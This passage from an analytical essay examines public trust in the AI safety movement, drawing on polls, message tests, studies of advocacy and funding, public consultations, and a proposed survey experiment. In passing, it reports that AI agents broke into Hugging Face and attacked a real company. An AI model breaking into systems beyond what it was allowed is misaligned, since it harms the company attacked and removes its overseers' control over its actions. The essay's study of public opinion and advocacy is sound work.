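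These results apply only partly to AI. About half the British public supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests, so people had a familiar moderate group to compare with the radicals. Most people could not name a moderate AI safety group, and a frightening act may be the first thing they hear about the field. The studies also provide little evidence about the effects of an attempt to burn down a house with people in it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can make a whole movement feel tarnished, though confrontation can also make an issue more salient for everyone.

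In a 2025 report on AI, Social Change Lab concluded that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Its researchers thought social movements might suit a fast-moving and unpredictable technology because they can press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public already wants. They reasoned from movements for other causes and did not measure what AI protests have achieved. Rogers added that the climate movement can tolerate very different tactics because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She suggested that AI groups might meet regularly to look for a shared goal.

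The New Orleans declaration was an attempt at this, but it set out 33 principles, which work less well than a single goal. Insulate Britain, Rogers's example of a successful radical flank, had a much narrower aim. It blocked major roads in 2021 and was unpopular for it, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Those groups could ask for something a government knew how to do and many householders wanted. Independent testing before release is the nearest equivalent in AI safety. The marchers in San Francisco instead asked for a promise that each company could refuse by citing its competitors.

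## What surveys and experiments show about trust

Legislators, unions and donors acted for many reasons in Washington, Brussels and California, so their behaviour alone cannot show that closed-door work reduces people's trust in the AI safety field. Pollsters can ask people directly whom they believe, and experimenters can give information to only one of two groups and compare their answers. The polls of 2025 and 2026 contain a good deal about AI companies and the government, but very little about AI safety researchers.

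### Whom people trust with AI

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, and the margin of error was 3.5 points.

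The fieldwork ended two days before six technology executives signed the White House accord, so the poll can't show whether the accord reassured anyone. The 86% is more convincing than most such figures because the question mentioned a downside, though it left out others. Claims Journal reports that 69% of the same respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China in AI, and it is unclear how they would rank that against safety.

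An earlier poll, which Tavern Research conducted for the campaign group Demand Progress in late 2025, came closer to the subject of lobbying. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that, among the 2,257 likely voters surveyed, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies "have too much influence over AI policy". Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to give safety enough priority. Demand Progress had an interest in these answers because it was campaigning against preemption, but Quinnipiac, which was not part of that campaign, later found similar distrust.

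Many people still want AI companies to handle safety or regulation themselves. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), a pollster's press release about a survey of 2,840 voters, reports that 43% thought AI companies should be responsible for AI safety, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent third party. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 University of Toronto survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which respondents preferred that AI developers do the regulating even though only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

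The word "responsible" may explain this. A tenant can hold a landlord responsible for fire safety and still want an inspector to check the alarms. Voters can also want several bodies to share responsibility. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 51% gave it to the federal government and 39% to the states. These figures do not show that voters trust the companies.

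Governments don't inspire much confidence either. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 67% of American adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents worry that the government has no plan for workers whose industries AI displaces. Low trust in government isn't limited to AI or the United States. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2024 OECD survey in which an average of 39% of people in member countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government.

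The best-known survey to compare trust in scientists and nonprofits with trust in other groups dates back to June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's best interests. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half in the US military. Confidence in technology companies and nonprofits was slightly lower, and the survey gave OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit.

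Those answers predate ChatGPT, and they concern building AI, not advising on the rules for it. Still, they suggest that the AI safety field may be less trusted because it developed mostly outside universities. A professor who briefs a senator starts with some trust that an unfamiliar nonprofit has to earn.

### High support, low priority

Support for caution is high in almost every poll. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fox News found in May 2026 that 77% of 1,002 registered voters considered federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of about 3,500 people in Britain in late 2024, 72% said laws and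 regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

These figures drop sharply when people have to weigh AI against their other concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a particularly stark example from a poll for the magazine The Argument. Three other surveys had similar results: a September poll in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), a five-country survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), and an exit poll in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026).

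| Source | Sample | When asked about AI alone | When compared with other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 6% put AI among their top two issues |
| Gold | 1,502 US registered voters, September 2026 | Half say AI is moving too fast | AI came last of 13 issues |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | About 2,000 people in each of five countries, June 2025 | 31% are confident that AI will benefit humanity | AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |
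| CBS News | Thousands of US voters, November 2026 | Over half call AI data centres a major factor in their vote | The economy came first, then the state of democracy |

In the poll for The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2% both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI that highly. Rounding makes the exact share uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

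That is hard to explain if people mean what they say. Some may think extinction is likely only in the distant future, or that no politician could prevent it. Others may pick the more dramatic answer when a pollster offers it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to campaigners because a concrete proposal might move people who feel helpless but wouldn't move those who never really believed their answer.

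The September poll, in which AI came last, is somewhat more credible because of its source. Alex Bores, who campaigns on AI regulation, commissioned it for a new organisation after losing his primary, and he had no reason to want that result.

In the midterm exit poll (CBS News, 2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. The figure for data centres, a little over half, is modest by comparison.

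People reacted less to the summer's AI accidents than to the prospect of data centres near them. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face, a company few people had heard of. Over the same period, opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%.

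Polls offer mixed evidence on the fear that campaigning will make AI safety a partisan issue. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times. But most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and few Americans thought either party handled AI better than the other. That would leave room for a cross-party coalition, at least until one party adopts AI safety as its own cause.

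Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, powerful people and institutions decide it. This helps explain why insider work can succeed, since an adviser who wants a testing rule faces no angry voters. But public inattention helps a technology company's lobbyist just as much, and it lets officials quietly drop rules that their predecessors adopted the same way.

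### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues think the AI safety field has been using the wrong message. They work for the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations and want to mobilise the public, so they have no objection to campaigning. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fall flat:

1. People avoid reminders of their own death. When a message confronts them with it, they tend to defend the beliefs they already hold.

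2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic.

3. People engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They then tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

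This is useful evidence about attention, but it doesn't settle what campaigners should do. Someone moved by a message about children will probably support rules for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that such concern will also create demand for measures against AI risk more broadly. Critics of coalitions doubt this, and a message test can't show whether it happens. The test also took place before AI agents attacked a real company, an event people could then connect with loss of control.

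Later polling also casts some doubt on the first of their three reasons. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so most people can at least contemplate the idea. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A campaign against misuse would start with a larger audience than one against loss of control, though a third of the country is still a large group.

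Rights groups have also complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

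Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' worries, so their result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of fear that campaigners must divide among risks, but weaker evidence about politics. A voter can worry about both biased hiring software and extinction, but a two-day summit has a limited agenda and a legislature has limited time. The organisations that wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit objected mainly to how his government was using its time.

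Much less is known about who should deliver the message. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research on elections since the 1940s in which people took their views largely from opinion leaders they knew in their own communities. If the same holds for AI, a union representative or a pastor may persuade people whom a researcher from Berkeley cannot. In the rival polls on California's SB 1047, the bill's lead shrank further after pollsters listed its prominent supporters and opponents. This hints that the names influenced respondents, but they had also heard more arguments by then.

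### Advocacy, money and belief in experts

People might believe an expert less if they learn that the expert campaigns for a policy or takes money from an interested party. The well-known experiments on this come from climate science and medicine, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to a call for a specific policy. His credibility stayed high for five of the six statements, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the statements changed people's trust in climate scientists generally.

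This should reassure AI safety researchers who fear losing their reputation by speaking publicly. In the exception, the audience seems to have reacted to the specific measure the scientist wanted, not to his advocacy in general. A researcher who calls for independent testing, which 86% of Americans support, probably risks little. One who calls for a less popular measure may lose some credibility, whether the request appears in a newspaper or in a memo that later leaks. But climate scientists were already a familiar group, and people may be quicker to judge the whole field of AI safety by one researcher if they have heard of no others.

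The source of funding has a clearer effect on trust. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named a government agency or didn't mention funding. Doctors had less confidence in trials funded by a company and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whether the trial was well or poorly designed.

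Doctors are trained to judge a trial by its methods, yet they still rated good trials lower because of who paid for them. Ordinary readers, who can't assess a technical report on AI, have even more reason to judge it by who funded it. An AI safety group that discloses a grant from a donor with shares in an AI company should therefore expect people to believe its research somewhat less, even if the research is excellent. That makes the field's reluctance to publicise its funding easier to understand. But the experiment doesn't show that secrecy is safe, because it didn't test how doctors react when they believe a trial is independent and then discover the company's money.

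The evidence on AI money specifically is weaker. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that advocates strong AI rules, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the midterms. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. About three in five Republicans said the same.

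People predict their own behaviour poorly, especially when they learn from the question about money they would otherwise never have noticed. Most of the candidates whom Leading the Future supported won in November. Many were in safe seats, so the money may have reduced their vote without changing the result. But if voters were as hostile to AI money as the poll suggests, the money should have done more visible damage. The question also makes no exception for money spent on safety, so voters who dislike AI companies' money in politics may object to Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action too.

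### Does taking part make people accept a rule?

Governments often invite the public to comment on AI policy, partly in the hope of building trust. Aaronson and Moreno compared three such exercises.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Openly released AI models | National plan for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | February to March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
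| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of those published) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |

The American total is about one submission per million people. Officials had announced the consultation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and in speeches at Washington think tanks. They asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In Colombia, the ministry released its draft plan two days before comments opened but did not attach it to the invitation, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. Three civil society organisations and one person classed as an individual took part.

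Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft, though the ministry told the researchers its staff had analysed and used the comments. An American official said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns", but the agency's report did not explain how the comments had affected its contents.

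Aaronson and Moreno's verdict seems harsh on Australia. Besides inviting submissions, its government held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. It then published a response that linked some requests to actions, including a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge all this. The government created the group because people asked for one, so it responded to them at least a little, even though the group closed within a year.

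The American comments also suggest that the public would not necessarily back the AI safety field if officials listened to it. The anonymous individuals who wrote in strongly favoured open-source AI, which many safety researchers consider dangerous when the models are powerful enough. Officials who followed the submissions closely would have moved away from what those researchers wanted. However, a few hundred volunteers don't represent the country, and people with a stake in open models had the most reason to write.

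Aaronson and Moreno believe that such exercises are unlikely to build trust, but they studied documents and did not ask participants how they felt afterwards. The best support for their view is an OECD survey they cite, in which an average of only 32% of people in member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

An experiment in another field shows that taking part can matter a great deal when it decides the outcome. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either at a meeting of representatives or by a vote open to all villagers. People in the villages that voted were much more satisfied with the outcome and more willing to contribute to the project, although the projects chosen were not very different.

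If this finding carries over to AI, people might accept a testing rule more readily in a country where they voted on it than in one that adopted nearly the same rule without a vote. But a village well is easier to understand than a frontier model. The villagers also cast votes that counted, and none of the three governments offered commenters anything like that.

Citizens' assemblies are meant to combine expertise with public decision-making. A cross-section of the population spends time with experts and then tries to agree on recommendations. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues for giving such assemblies the authority to set binding goals for AI, and cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules. Helping to set rules is a weaker power than setting binding goals, so people might answer differently about a panel that could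 overrule Congress.

Assemblies on AI have so far had little power. The People's Panel held at the time of the Bletchley summit could not show whether other people in Britain would trust a rule more because the panel's dozen members had approved it. Finding that out would require a survey of people who were not on the panel.

### How to test the central claim

None of these polls or experiments tests whether people trust AI safety researchers less after learning that they work behind closed doors, and probably no other study had done so by spring 2025. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments. Human-level general AI, the AI safety field's main concern, was "almost absent" from the studies that collected data. The review's search ended in March 2025, and someone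 may have run the experiment since.

It would not be difficult to do. Participants would read a short story about a researcher who sends a minister's adviser a memo recommending that the government test AI models before release. The experimenters would vary three details at random:

- **The route.** Either she publishes the memo on the day she sends it, or she keeps it private.
- **The money.** Her organisation lives on its members' dues, or on grants from one billionaire who owns shares in an AI company.
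- **The aim.** The memo mentions her fear that AI could cause human extinction, or it leaves that fear out and the reader learns of it separately.

That makes eight versions of the story. The wording about the private memo should be neutral, because saying that a journalist exposed it would make almost anyone look guilty. After reading, participants would rate the researcher's competence and her honesty about her motives, and separately say whether they support the testing rule. They would also rate AI safety researchers in general, to see whether any damage to her reputation extends to them.

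With about 3,100 participants, the experimenters would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if any one of the three details lowered the share of people who trust her from 50% to 45%. They would need about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same size in how much harm secrecy does when the money comes from a billionaire.

The result could help settle an argument within the field. If the private memo lowers trust by itself, Holly Elmore and other critics of back-room deals are right about the mechanism, and publishing memos should help. If the billionaire lowers trust just as much in the open version, Richard Ngo's account fits better. If hiding the fear of extinction lowers trust most, the lesson would be closer to Gabriel Alfour's view that advisers may talk in private as long as they say what they believe.

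Some participants should read the same story with a union official or a company's lobbyist in place of the researcher. If people dislike private influence whoever has it, a drop in trust would not be specific to AI safety. The experimenters should also repeat the study with legislators' staff and journalists. An adviser who values discretion might trust the researcher more for keeping the memo private, while a reporter might trust her less.

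Even a large effect would need careful interpretation, because an experiment tells every participant something that most people will never hear. Suppose that trust falls by ten points among those who hear about the private memo, but only one voter in 50 hears about it. Average trust among voters then falls by 0.2 points. A much larger share of congressional staff would hear about such a memo, and the same ten-point loss among them could end a researcher's access.
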